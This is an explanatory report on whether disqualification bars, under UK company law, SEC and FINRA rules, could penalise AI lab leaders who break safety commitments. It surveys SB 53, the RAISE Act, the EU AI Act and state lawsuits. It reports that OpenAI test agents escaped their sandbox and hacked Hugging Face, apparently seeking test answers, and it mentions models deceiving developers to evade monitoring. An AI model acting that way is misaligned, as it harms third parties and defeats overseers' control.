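# Officer and Director Disqualification as a Penalty for AI Safety Failures

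## What a personal bar is, and what now happens when an AI lab breaks a safety commitment

Officer and director disqualification is a legal penalty that bars a person from running companies, usually for a fixed number of years. In March 2018, for example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that polices what companies tell investors, accused Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, of raising more than $700 million by exaggerating what the firm's technology could do. Holmes settled without admitting or denying the charge, and agreed to pay $500,000, give up voting control of Theranos, and not serve as an officer or director of any public company for ten years. The bar did not cover Theranos, which was private, and Holmes continued to run it for another three months.

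A personal bar is an order or agreement that forbids a named person to hold certain posts or work in a certain industry. Examples include disqualification under UK company law, the SEC's officer-and-director bar, and bars from the brokerage business imposed by FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Most bars rest on a finding that the person's conduct shows they are unfit for the post.

A bar differs from the other consequences an executive can face. A board that dismisses its chief executive ends one job at one company, and a rival can hire that person immediately. A personal fine, like Holmes's $500,000, takes money but doesn't restrict future jobs. Civil liability requires executives to compensate the people they harmed in proportion to the loss. Prison does keep a person from running a company during the sentence, but a prosecutor must first prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt,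 while a regulator can usually obtain a bar on the lower standard of proof that civil courts use. In January 2022, nearly four years after the bar, a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors, and the judge sentenced her to more than eleven years in prison.

The usual alternative to all of these is to fine the company. Shareholders ultimately bear the fine, while the people who made the decision may lose nothing.

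Penalties can prevent harm in three ways. General deterrence is the effect on people who haven't been punished, such as other founders who might read about Holmes and become more careful with their claims. Specific deterrence is the effect on the person punished, for example if Holmes behaved better afterwards for fear of a second penalty. Incapacitation means keeping Holmes out of posts in which she could mislead investors, and it works even if nobody is deterred. A company fine can deter people, but it cannot keep anyone out of such posts.

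### Promises and duties

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety commitment is a frontier lab's public promise about testing, safeguards, security or the conditions under which it will release a model. Labs collect their promises on the most severe risks in a document called a safety framework.

The most prominent recent commitment is an accord that six executives signed with President Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the six were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. The accord's four voluntary steps include requirements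 that each company put "robust internal controls" in place, have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports.

The accord sets no penalty for a breach, and the six people who signed it would face no legal consequences if their companies ignored it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Some of the steps repeat what the companies already did or had already promised, and the text leaves open the possibility that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein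 Center for Internet and Society, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

A voluntary promise can later become legally binding. Labs wrote their safety frameworks voluntarily at first. California then passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so a lab in California that breaks its own framework now also breaks the law. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) uses the title phrase for this approach, in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices and gives public bodies the power to check what the companies claim.

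The lab writes the framework and can also change it. Under the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's permission. A lab can therefore lawfully drop a commitment it finds inconvenient, provided it does so openly and before breaching it.

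Voluntary promises can also acquire legal force through laws against deceptive business practices, which American states have long had. A company that tells the public it runs its tests under strict controls when it does not may have deceived its customers. Most of the enforcement described below relies on such laws.

### What a breach costs

California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the European Union's AI Act penalize frontier labs that break their safety duties. The RAISE Act closely follows SB 53. The AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models, and those with the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

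| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The developer, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The developer, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The provider of the general-purpose model |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
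| Who enforces | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Fines since 2 August 2026 |
| Personal bar | None | None | None |

SB 53 penalizes developers for four kinds of conduct: failing to publish or send a required document, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or about compliance with their framework, failing to report a serious incident, and failing to follow their own framework. It exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same four violations. It also requires developers to register, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day they fail to file.

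The American penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies that would pay them. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a lab at the $500 million revenue threshold and 0.01% for a lab with revenue of $10 billion. The European cap for a lab with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million. Amendments to SB 53 cut California's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York made the same cut for a first violation and lowered the maximum for later ones from $30 million to $3 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. Neither statute caps the total penalty for multiple violations.

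None of the three laws extends its fines to officers or directors, and none lets a court or regulator remove a person from a post. On a very literal reading, the laws might reach an individual, because SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a "person" who has trained a frontier model, New York's definition of "person" expressly includes individuals, and the EU definition of a provider covers natural persons. But the two American penalties for broken frameworks apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and in all three laws the party that trains and supplies the model is the company, not the executive who orders a premature release. The Commission has a strong power to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but using it leaves the management in place.

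New York's RAISE Act now provides only for monetary penalties, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* shows. The codified penalty section does not include injunctions, which Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* lists among the New York remedies and which a court might have used to order someone out of a job. The section also rules out private lawsuits under the Act. California lets employees sue only when a developer retaliates against staff who report dangers, as the law firm Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) explains.

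SB 53 mentions officers and directors once, in those same whistleblower rules. A large developer must run an anonymous reporting channel for safety staff, and must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least every quarter, except with an officer whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. The provision carries no personal penalty, but it creates a dated record of what the leadership had been told. That record would be valuable evidence in any system that punished leaders for ignoring warnings.

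### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks after the law took effect, when a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated it by releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Only the attorney general can sue under the statute, and no such suit is publicly known as of early December 2026.

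A much larger incident occurred in July, while OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations of experimental models with reduced safeguards. AI agents built on those models escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over about two and a half days. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets, apparently looking for the test answers. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had bypassed the controls and said it was building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring.

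SB 53 fit this event poorly. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other kinds of harm count when a catastrophic risk has materialized, meaning an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also qualify, under further conditions. Legislators had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that result in actual harm, according to the Assembly analysis. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers the gap a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

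State attorneys general turned to older laws instead. Alabama issued a subpoena in August, and the headline of its announcement named the chief executive as well as the company (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California followed with its own subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on 16 November.

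California's suit against OpenAI is the closest thing yet to a penalty for a broken safety commitment. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls over its experiments, failed to comply with its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. It blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation, an allegation that Johnson (2026) treats as central to the case in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. According to the state, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those occasions. No court has ruled on these allegations.

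The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition statute and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state seeks court orders, restitution, the surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the civil penalty would be $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people a statement misled, so the penalty could be far higher. The complaint names no executive for now, but it also lists "Does 1-100", a standard California placeholder that lets the state add defendants later, including individuals.

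In June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, Florida sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they had ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company and put children at risk (Fortune, 2026). The state wants civil penalties and a court order against the company, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. This is a product-liability and deceptive-practices case about ChatGPT's effects on its users, and it has little to do with safety frameworks. But if Florida wins against Altman personally, it will be the first to establish that a state can hold the head of an AI lab liable in civil court for decisions about safety.

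### Proposals to reach individuals

Giorgos Tsetis, an investor in Anthropic and xAI who co-founded the hair-growth supplement company Nutrafol, argues for going further. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026), he says executives should face personal legal consequences when they release a system they know poses serious risks, when they ignore their safety teams or deny them resources, or when they hide problems from regulators and the public. He objects that company fines are "just another line item", while the leaders stand to make billions from the same decisions. He leaves open whether the liability should be civil or criminal, and he does not want to punish honest failure.

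Tsetis adds to the familiar complaint an account of how personal exposure affects a manager. He writes that a company can use a checklist to decide what to test, but personal exposure makes its leader worry about whatever the list omits. In his account, the leader makes sure that bad news reaches the top before anyone can soften it, and becomes willing to delay a product when money is at stake. This is plausible, but it is one founder's recollection of a successful business, and it cannot show how the founder would have behaved without personal exposure.

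The supplement trade is a useful comparison because American food and drug law is unusually hard on individuals. The Supreme Court has twice upheld the criminal conviction of a senior officer for violations that employees had committed, first in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and again in *United States v. Park* (1975). An officer can be convicted without having taken part in the violation or known about it, but one who was powerless to prevent it has a defense. Slabe (2026) cites both cases in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, but wants the criminal law to target the company.

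Darryl Slabe argues that the July attack would have been a series of crimes if humans had carried it out. But an AI agent is not a legal person, and the ordinary rules for convicting a company require an employee or senior manager with a guilty mind. Slabe proposes a new offense to fill this gap, modeled on the UK offense of failing to prevent fraud. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed it, with internal use counting as deployment. The company, which holds the evidence about its safeguards, would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. A public trial would therefore focus on the quality of those safeguards.

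The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed a rival design that would treat a company's AI as if it were an employee, so that existing corporate criminal law applied. Slabe objects that this makes the company's precautions irrelevant to its guilt and still leaves a court to infer a state of mind from patterns of conduct. Gabriel Weil has proposed another, which would make developers pay for the damage their systems cause, however careful they had been. Slabe has some sympathy for this approach in civil law, but thinks that convicting a careful lab of a crime would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express.

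Slabe holds that a corporate conviction already harms the careers and reputations of the people behind the company, including its officers, while Tsetis thinks that penalties on the company don't reach them. If Slabe is right, a bar would add little to a sufficiently serious corporate penalty. Slabe also concedes that offenses of this kind rarely produce convictions and defends them as a way to change how the industry behaves, so Slabe's proposal relies on deterrence at least as much as a bar would.

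The harshest plan is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed in Congress by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would prohibit AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity, and would pause advanced development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Individuals who violate it would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that normally means forcing a company to dissolve. In their summary, Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The penalties apply to breaches of the ban and the pause, so a lab that merely skipped a promised test would not face them unless the new agency's rules imposed them. The summary lists no bar on individuals, so the founders of a dissolved company who stayed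 out of prison could start another.

No known bill or paper proposes a personal bar for the leaders of AI labs. Current proposals range from modest fines on companies to long prison terms for individuals, while other industries use bars for cases in between. A bar would take away the right to run the lab, which the head of a frontier lab may value more than money, and it does not require a criminal conviction. But a leader who is about to release a model with a promised test unfinished also has to weigh rivals, investors and the chance that nobody will ever find out. It is unclear whether a realistic threat of a bar would change that decision in cases where a fine on the company would not.

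## UK company-director disqualification

In the United Kingdom, a court can bar a person from running companies for up to 15 years under the *Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986*. British law has had some form of this penalty since the Companies Act 1928, according to INSOL Europe, an association of insolvency professionals. Most of the 1986 Act's procedures start with a company that has failed. The leading frontier labs are still trading, so the Act's relevance to their directors depends on how far it covers companies that have not failed.

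### What the Act forbids

Without a court's permission, a disqualified person may not serve as a company's director or receiver, or take any part, "directly or indirectly", in promoting, forming or managing a company. The person also may not act as an insolvency practitioner, even with permission. The ban covers companies that had nothing to do with the misconduct, and it normally starts three weeks after the order.

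Because the ban covers taking part in management "indirectly", a disqualified person cannot avoid it by taking another title. In *R v Campbell* (1984), a jury convicted a disqualified man of breaching his ban by working as a "management consultant" who advised a company on its finances and restructuring. The Court of Appeal held that such advice may well amount to indirect involvement in management. It approved a distinction between the central direction of a company, which the ban covers, and running one activity such as production or sales. In *Market Wizard* (1998), a judge added that a person can take part in management without having ultimate control, and adopted an Australian ruling that purely clerical or administrative work does not count. Hill (2022), in *Directors Disqualification*, reviews these cases and calls the law unsatisfactory because no single ruling contains a clear test.

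A disqualified chief executive who stayed at a lab as "senior adviser" and still helped decide which models to release would probably be committing an offence. The same person could probably work there as an engineer under someone else's direction. Disqualification does not affect a founder's shares, whereas Holmes had to give up voting control of Theranos in her SEC settlement.

### Four routes to a bar

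| | Conviction (section 2) | Failed or dissolved company (section 6) | Public interest (section 8) | Competition law (section 9A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | Nobody, if the convicting court acts itself; otherwise the Secretary of State, official receiver, liquidator, or a member or creditor of the company | Secretary of State, or the official receiver on the Secretary of State's direction | Secretary of State | Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) or a sector regulator |
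| What the court must find | A conviction for an indictable offence connected with promoting, forming, managing or closing a company | Insolvency or dissolution, and unfitness | Unfitness | A breach of competition law by the company, and unfitness |
| Must it disqualify? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Length | Up to 15 years (5 in a magistrates' court) | 2 to 15 years | Up to 15 years | Up to 15 years |

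The Secretary of State is the minister responsible for business, and the Insolvency Service, a government agency, investigates directors on the minister's behalf. The official receiver is a public official who handles court-ordered liquidations. An indictable offence is one serious enough for a jury to try.

Under section 6 of the *Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986*, a company becomes insolvent when it enters administration, when it goes into liquidation without enough assets to pay its debts, or when a creditor appoints an administrative receiver. The liquidator or administrator must report to the minister within three months on everyone who was a director in the previous three years. The minister has three years from the insolvency to apply to court to disqualify them, or longer with the court's permission. Nobody writes such a report on the directors of a solvent company. A 2021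 amendment extended section 6 to companies that dissolve without becoming insolvent, so directors can no longer avoid the section by having the company struck off.

Section 8 of the *Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986* applies whether or not the company is insolvent. The minister once needed a report or documents from certain official investigations before applying for a disqualification, but Parliament removed that condition in 2015, according to the amendment notes to the section. The High Court applied section 8 in *Secretary of State for Trade & Industry v Amiss & Ors* (2003). Jonathan Chapman ran an insurance broker at Lloyd's of London that quoted its clients higher premiums than the underwriters had agreed and took the difference. Eight such transactions produced more than $1.2 million. The firm went into liquidation in 1995 and the case dates from 2001, but section 8 has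 no time limit. The judge noted that a court may decline to disqualify an unfit director under this section, though that would be unusual. Chapman was disqualified for nine years, according to Maitland Chambers' *Re J A Chapman & Co Ltd*.

Section 9A has its own test of unfitness, which requires the court to consider whether the director contributed to the company's breach of competition law, had reasonable grounds to suspect it and did nothing, or ought to have known about it. A director can contribute without realizing that the conduct was illegal. The breaches include anticompetitive agreements, abuse of a dominant position and, under a 2024 statute, violations of the conduct rules for digital companies with "strategic market status". According to the law firm Hill Dickinson, the CMA secured its first disqualification in December 2016, when Daniel Aston, managing director of the online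 seller Trod, agreed to a five-year ban over the company's pricing.

The Act also covers repeated failures to file company documents, wrongful trading, and promoting tax avoidance. Undischarged bankrupts and some people under sanctions may not run companies, even if no court has disqualified them.

### How a court decides that someone is unfit

Schedule 1 to the *Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986* lists what a court must consider, except in competition cases. The court considers how far the person was responsible for a company's material breach of "any applicable legislative or other requirement" or for its insolvency, how often this happened, and how much harm the person's conduct caused or could have caused. For directors, it also considers breaches of their duties to the company and of the legal obligations attached to the post. Because potential harm counts, a court does not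 have to wait until serious harm has occurred.

Courts use the factors as a guide to a broader judgment. New Law Journal's *Company* (2010) summarizes a ruling from that year in which the test was whether the director's conduct as a whole, allowing for extenuating circumstances, fell below the standards of "probity and competence" appropriate for directors. New Law Journal also reported another 2010 ruling, which held that an earlier version of the list was not exhaustive. An ordinary commercial misjudgment is not enough to disqualify a director. According to Maitland Chambers' *Ghassemian v Secretary of State for Trade and Industry* (2006), failing to cooperate with a regulator can be. If a British authority could prove obstruction of the kind that California alleges against OpenAI, it could use that against the directors responsible, separately from any failure in testing.

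The length of the ban follows guidelines from the Court of Appeal's *Re Sevenoaks Stationers (Retail) Ltd* (1990). The court set three brackets:

- two to five years for cases that are "relatively, not very serious"
- six to ten years for serious cases
- more than ten years for particularly serious cases, which may include a second disqualification

The judges wanted more consistency. In 1989, the High Court had disqualified directors for more than five years in only one of 115 section 6 cases, while county courts had done so in 18 of 123. Judges now use the same brackets under sections 8 and 9A. In a recent case in the lowest bracket, a director received a four-year ban for neglecting duties at companies linked to the Atherton scheme, which helped the directors of struggling firms walk away from their debts (Insolvency Service's *Four-year ban for director who neglected duties*).

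The standard example of a failure to supervise is the collapse of Barings, then Britain's oldest investment bank, in February 1995. *Directors' Duties*, a University of Zurich case study, describes how Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost £827 million while appearing to earn a large share of the group's profits. His superiors left him in charge of both the trading and the back office that processed it. They never had his remarkable profits independently assessed and did not challenge his growing requests for cash, which reached £300 million.

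In the Barings case, Mr Justice Jonathan Parker held that directors must keep learning enough about the business to do their jobs. They may delegate work and trust competent people to a reasonable extent, but they must still supervise them. The supervision required depends on the company and on the director's role and pay. The judge disqualified Andrew Tuckey, the group's deputy chairman, for four years, Anthony Gamby for five, and Ronald Baker, who was responsible for Leeson's product, for six. He did so for serious incompetence, because only a high degree of incompetence makes a director unfit. Seven other Barings directors were also disqualified.

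Being deceived is not a complete defense. The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Trade & Industry v Griffiths & Ors* (1997), usually called *Westmid*, concerned two directors of a packing company who had trusted a domineering colleague for 13 years and never studied the annual accounts. The court said that they had "inescapable personal responsibilities" and were lucky to receive the two-year minimum. The law firm Mills & Reeve's *Disqualification of non-executive director* (2022) points out that the Act also does not distinguish between executives and outside directors.

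The case of Finelist, a listed company, is closer to what might happen on a lab's board. According to CMS's *Delegation or abdication?* (2005), its deputy chairman, a non-executive, failed to deal properly with serious allegations about its finances and finance director. The court disqualified him for three years and the chief executive for four. Safety staff at a lab might bring similar warnings to a director. But courts accept wide delegation in some settings. In the litigation over the charity Kids Company, the judge recognized that volunteer trustees often need to leave a great deal to a chief executive (Birketts' *Kids Company and the delegation of authority*).

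### Undertakings and permission to act

Since 2001, a director has been able to avoid a trial by offering an undertaking, which imposes the same ban as a court order. The minister may accept it after concluding that the conditions for disqualification appear to be met and that a settlement serves the public interest. In competition cases, the Competition and Markets Authority or the sector regulator decides whether to accept. The ban can last up to 15 years, and must last at least two if the company failed or was dissolved. The director can later ask a court to shorten or end the ban.

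Chapman's co-director Roger Ingles gave a five-year undertaking shortly before the trial, and the minister dropped the case against him. An undertaking saves both sides time and money but produces no judgment. If the first British case about a broken AI safety commitment ended this way, other labs would still not know whether a court would consider such a breach a sign of unfitness.

Under section 17, a court can permit a disqualified person to work at specified companies, often on strict conditions. The authority that obtained the ban must appear and raise any relevant concerns. The court weighs the importance of protecting the public from a repeat of the misconduct against the need for the person to act as a director (O'Hanlon, 1998, reporting on one of the Barings rulings in *Law Report*).

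Permission to keep acting as a director can leave a disqualification with little practical effect. The two *Westmid* directors received permission on the day they were disqualified, and went on running the same business through a new company that had bought its assets. The founder of a lab could similarly argue that the company depends on them. *In Re Barings Plc* suggests a stricter approach, in which a court might exceptionally let someone serve as a non-executive director of named companies if this seemed necessary and the original misconduct was unrelated. A chief executive who wanted to resume releasing models at the same lab would fail the requirement that the misconduct be unrelated.

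### What happens to people who break the ban

Breaking a disqualification is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. A person who manages a company while disqualified also becomes personally responsible for the debts the company takes on during that time. So does any manager who knowingly acts on a disqualified person's instructions without the court's permission. Frontier labs sign contracts worth billions, so this rule would give a new chief executive a strong reason not to take orders from a disqualified predecessor.

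A compensation order makes a disqualified director pay for losses that the misconduct behind the disqualification caused to creditors of an insolvent or dissolved company. The Secretary of State can apply to a court for one within two years of the disqualification. The money goes to the creditors or to the company's assets. A member of the public harmed by an AI system would benefit only as a creditor, for instance after winning damages that the company could not pay.

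### Foreign companies and directors

Under the Act, a court can disqualify people of any nationality or country of residence. The Act's definition of "company" covers companies registered in Great Britain and any others that a British court could wind up as unregistered companies, which can include a foreign company with a sufficient connection to Great Britain. Sections 6 and 8 require misconduct at such a company, but the court can then also consider the person's conduct as a director of companies abroad. Section 2 covers offenses connected with overseas companies, and a related provision covers convictions in foreign courts.

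The Act also reaches people who control a company without sitting on its board. A "director" is anyone who does a director's job, whatever their title. A shadow director is someone, other than a professional adviser, whose instructions the board usually follows. In *Official Receiver v Stojevic & Anor*, the judge called it "clearly wrong" to suggest that the court had no jurisdiction over a defendant because he was merely a shadow director. If a court disqualifies a director for conduct that followed someone else's instructions, it can also disqualify the person who gave those instructions. This could matter for an American lab whose British subsidiary follows its instructions.

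The ban uses the same definition of "company", so it would not stop a disqualified person from running an American company with no real connection to Britain. It would also be hard to enforce against someone who lived abroad and stayed there.

### Protection or punishment?

British judges have disagreed about the purpose of disqualification. In *Re Lo-Line Electric Motors* (1988), Sir Nicolas Browne-Wilkinson said that the main aim of an earlier version of the law was to protect the public from people whose records showed them to be a danger to creditors and others. Later courts often repeated this and said that disqualification was not a punishment. A 2000 ruling that INSOL Europe quotes counted employees and customers as part of the public. Judges have relied on this protective view to let section 6 proceedings continue against directors whom a criminal court had already punished, reasoning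 that the two processes serve different purposes.

The Court of Appeal took a different view in *Westmid*. It said that fixing the length of a ban is "little different from any sentencing exercise", and that the length must reflect the gravity of the conduct and contain a deterrent element. It reasoned that cases take years to reach court, and that section 6 requires the court to disqualify even directors who have reformed by then and are no longer dangerous. It concluded that such a ban protects the public in a wider sense, by deterring both that director and others. Other courts have also used the language of sentencing. In 1998, the criminal division of the Court of Appeal cut a ten-year ban to three years after consulting what LCCSA's *R v Anthony Glen Edwards* (1998) calls the "sentencing brackets".

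*Westmid* describes the system more accurately, because protection alone cannot explain a compulsory two-year ban for someone who is now harmless. It still takes protection into account, but it separates three decisions. The court first decides from past misconduct whether the director is unfit. It then sets the length of the ban according to the gravity of that misconduct, with allowance for matters such as age, health, an admission and later good behavior. Future danger matters most in the third decision, when the director asks for permission to act despite the ban. A court that follows *Westmid* could disqualify the head of a lab who had since repaired its testing program, partly to warn the heads of other labs.

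### A worked example

Suppose an American lab has promised to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons. It develops and sells its models partly through a British subsidiary, and the chief executive sits on the subsidiary's board. To beat a rival, the chief executive releases a model through the subsidiary without the promised test. Both companies are solvent, and the model has not harmed anyone.

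Section 2 would not apply unless the chief executive had also committed a crime, and breaking a promise is not a crime in itself. Lying to investors about the missing test could be fraud. A conviction for that would allow a ban of up to 15 years, as would a conviction for skipping the test if a statute made that an indictable offense.

Section 6 would not apply because the subsidiary is neither insolvent nor dissolved. If the model later caused a disaster and the damages ruined the subsidiary, the minister would have three years from the insolvency to apply for disqualification, and the court would have to disqualify a director it found unfit. The strongest route to disqualification would therefore become available only after the harm the test was supposed to prevent.

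An application under section 9A would fail because skipping a safety test does not by itself breach competition law. It could succeed if rival labs had secretly agreed to drop their tests, or if the lab had strategic market status and the release broke one of the conduct rules imposed on it. A pact between labs to delay their releases for safety might carry more risk under this section than one lab's broken promise.

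Section 8 is the realistic route to disqualification. The minister would have to decide that a ban served the public interest and then persuade the High Court that the chief executive was unfit. The potential for harm would count against the chief executive, though the minister would need evidence of what the untested model could have done. The main obstacle is that the promise was voluntary. Schedule 1 refers to breaches of a "legislative or other requirement", and a promise that the lab can withdraw at any time is hard to describe as a requirement.

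California's SB 53 might help the minister because it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Schedule 1 covers breaches by overseas companies and does not expressly limit them to breaches of British law. The minister could therefore argue that the chief executive was responsible for the parent company's breach of Californian law. No known ruling has addressed this argument.

The result would depend heavily on what the chief executive knew and said:

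- If the chief executive told customers that the test had taken place, the minister could allege dishonesty. Chapman's nine years suggest a ban in the middle bracket, although his misconduct also involved large secret profits.
- If the chief executive never asked whether the test had taken place, the case would resemble Barings, where the three directors received four to six years. A court might be more lenient where no loss had followed.
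- If the lab openly withdrew the promise before the release and explained why, the decision would look like a commercial judgment, and the application would probably fail.

If the chief executive was not on the British board, the minister would have to prove that they were a shadow director, or first disqualify a British director who had followed their instructions.

The P&O Ferries affair shows that the authorities can move slowly even when a breach seems clear. In March 2022, the company dismissed 786 workers without consulting their unions, and its chief executive, Peter Hebblethwaite, admitted that this broke the law. The Insolvency Service decided there was no realistic prospect of a criminal conviction but continued a civil investigation. That investigation was still open when Hebblethwaite resigned in 2025, according to BBC News' *P&O Ferries boss who sacked 800 staff quits*.

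A lab's chief executive could stay in the post throughout a similar delay, because courts have no power to suspend a director while a case is pending, as the Court of Appeal complained in *Westmid*. The lab might release several more models before a court made an order. The chief executive would then lose control of the subsidiary but might be able to keep running the American parent. The head of a lab based in London, such as Google DeepMind, would lose most of the job under the same order.

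## SEC bars, FINRA bars and FINRA expulsions

American law has no general equivalent of the UK's Company Directors Disqualification Act. The SEC can seek bars against people who have committed securities fraud, and FINRA can bar people from the brokerage business. Neither has authority over how an AI lab tests its models, but the SEC could still seek to bar an executive who broke a safety commitment and misled investors about it. FINRA has no such connection to AI labs, but its system for barring individuals is one of the most developed in American business. That system depends on conditions that do not yet exist in AI.

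### The SEC's two routes to a bar

Either a federal judge or the SEC can impose an officer-and-director bar. Judges get their power from section 20(e) of the Securities Act of 1933 and section 21(d)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Both provisions date from 1990 and allow a bar to last for life or for a set period, with or without conditions. Since 2021, the SEC has had ten years from the violation to ask for one.

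Section 20(e) applies to people who violated section 17(a)(1) of the 1933 Act, which bans schemes to defraud buyers of securities. Section 21(d)(2) applies to people who violated section 10(b) of the 1934 Act or the rules made under it. The main rule is Rule 10b-5, which prohibits lies and misleading half-truths in connection with buying or selling securities and covers insider trading. Under both sections, the SEC must prove scienter, which means intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness, so carelessness is not enough. The three Barings directors whom a British judge disqualified for serious incompetence would have escaped an SEC bar unless they had misled investors knowingly or recklessly.

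The administrative route dates from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It lets the SEC impose a bar in a cease-and-desist proceeding, which the agency hears itself, without a jury. The U.S. Code applies this power to violations of section 17(a)(1), and a parallel provision in the Code, *Cease-and-desist proceedings*, covers section 10(b). The defendant is entitled to notice and a hearing, and can appeal to a federal court.

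### What makes someone unfit

A defendant who committed fraud can be barred only if their conduct also demonstrates unfitness to be an officer or director. Until 2002, the statutes required "substantial unfitness".

The leading case on unfitness began with a false claim about product testing. Ratilal Patel was a founder, director and senior vice president of Par Pharmaceutical, which made generic drugs. In November 1987, Par asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a generic version of Maxzide, a blood-pressure drug. The application stated that Par had run the required studies on the product it meant to sell, but the tested version lacked one of the ingredients, and Par used a backdated certificate to hide the difference. Patel knew this when he sold 75,000 Par shares in early 1988 for about $1.6 million. When Par announced a recall in July 1989, its share price fell by almost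 29% in two trading days.

Patel pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the FDA and received 27 months in prison. The SEC sued him separately over the share sales, and the trial judge barred him for life. In the Second Circuit's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Ratilal K. Patel* (1995), the federal appeals court in New York approved six factors for judging unfitness:

- how egregious the securities violation was
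- whether the defendant was a repeat offender
- the defendant's role or position at the time
- the degree of scienter
- the defendant's financial stake in the violation
- the likelihood of further misconduct

The factors came from a 1992 article by the law professor Jayne Barnard. Judges may consider others and need not use all six. Patel argued that his deception of the FDA had nothing to do with insider trading, but the Second Circuit held that it counted because it had set the whole scheme in motion. The court still reversed the lifetime bar because the trial judge had not adequately explained why Patel was likely to offend again. It added that before imposing a lifetime bar, a judge should consider whether a shorter bar, or one limited to a particular industry, would be enough.

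A lab founder who certified a safety test that never took place, and then sold shares, would be in much the same position as Patel. But Patel was exposed to a bar because he sold shares. If he had kept them, the SEC would have had to show that he had defrauded investors in some other way.

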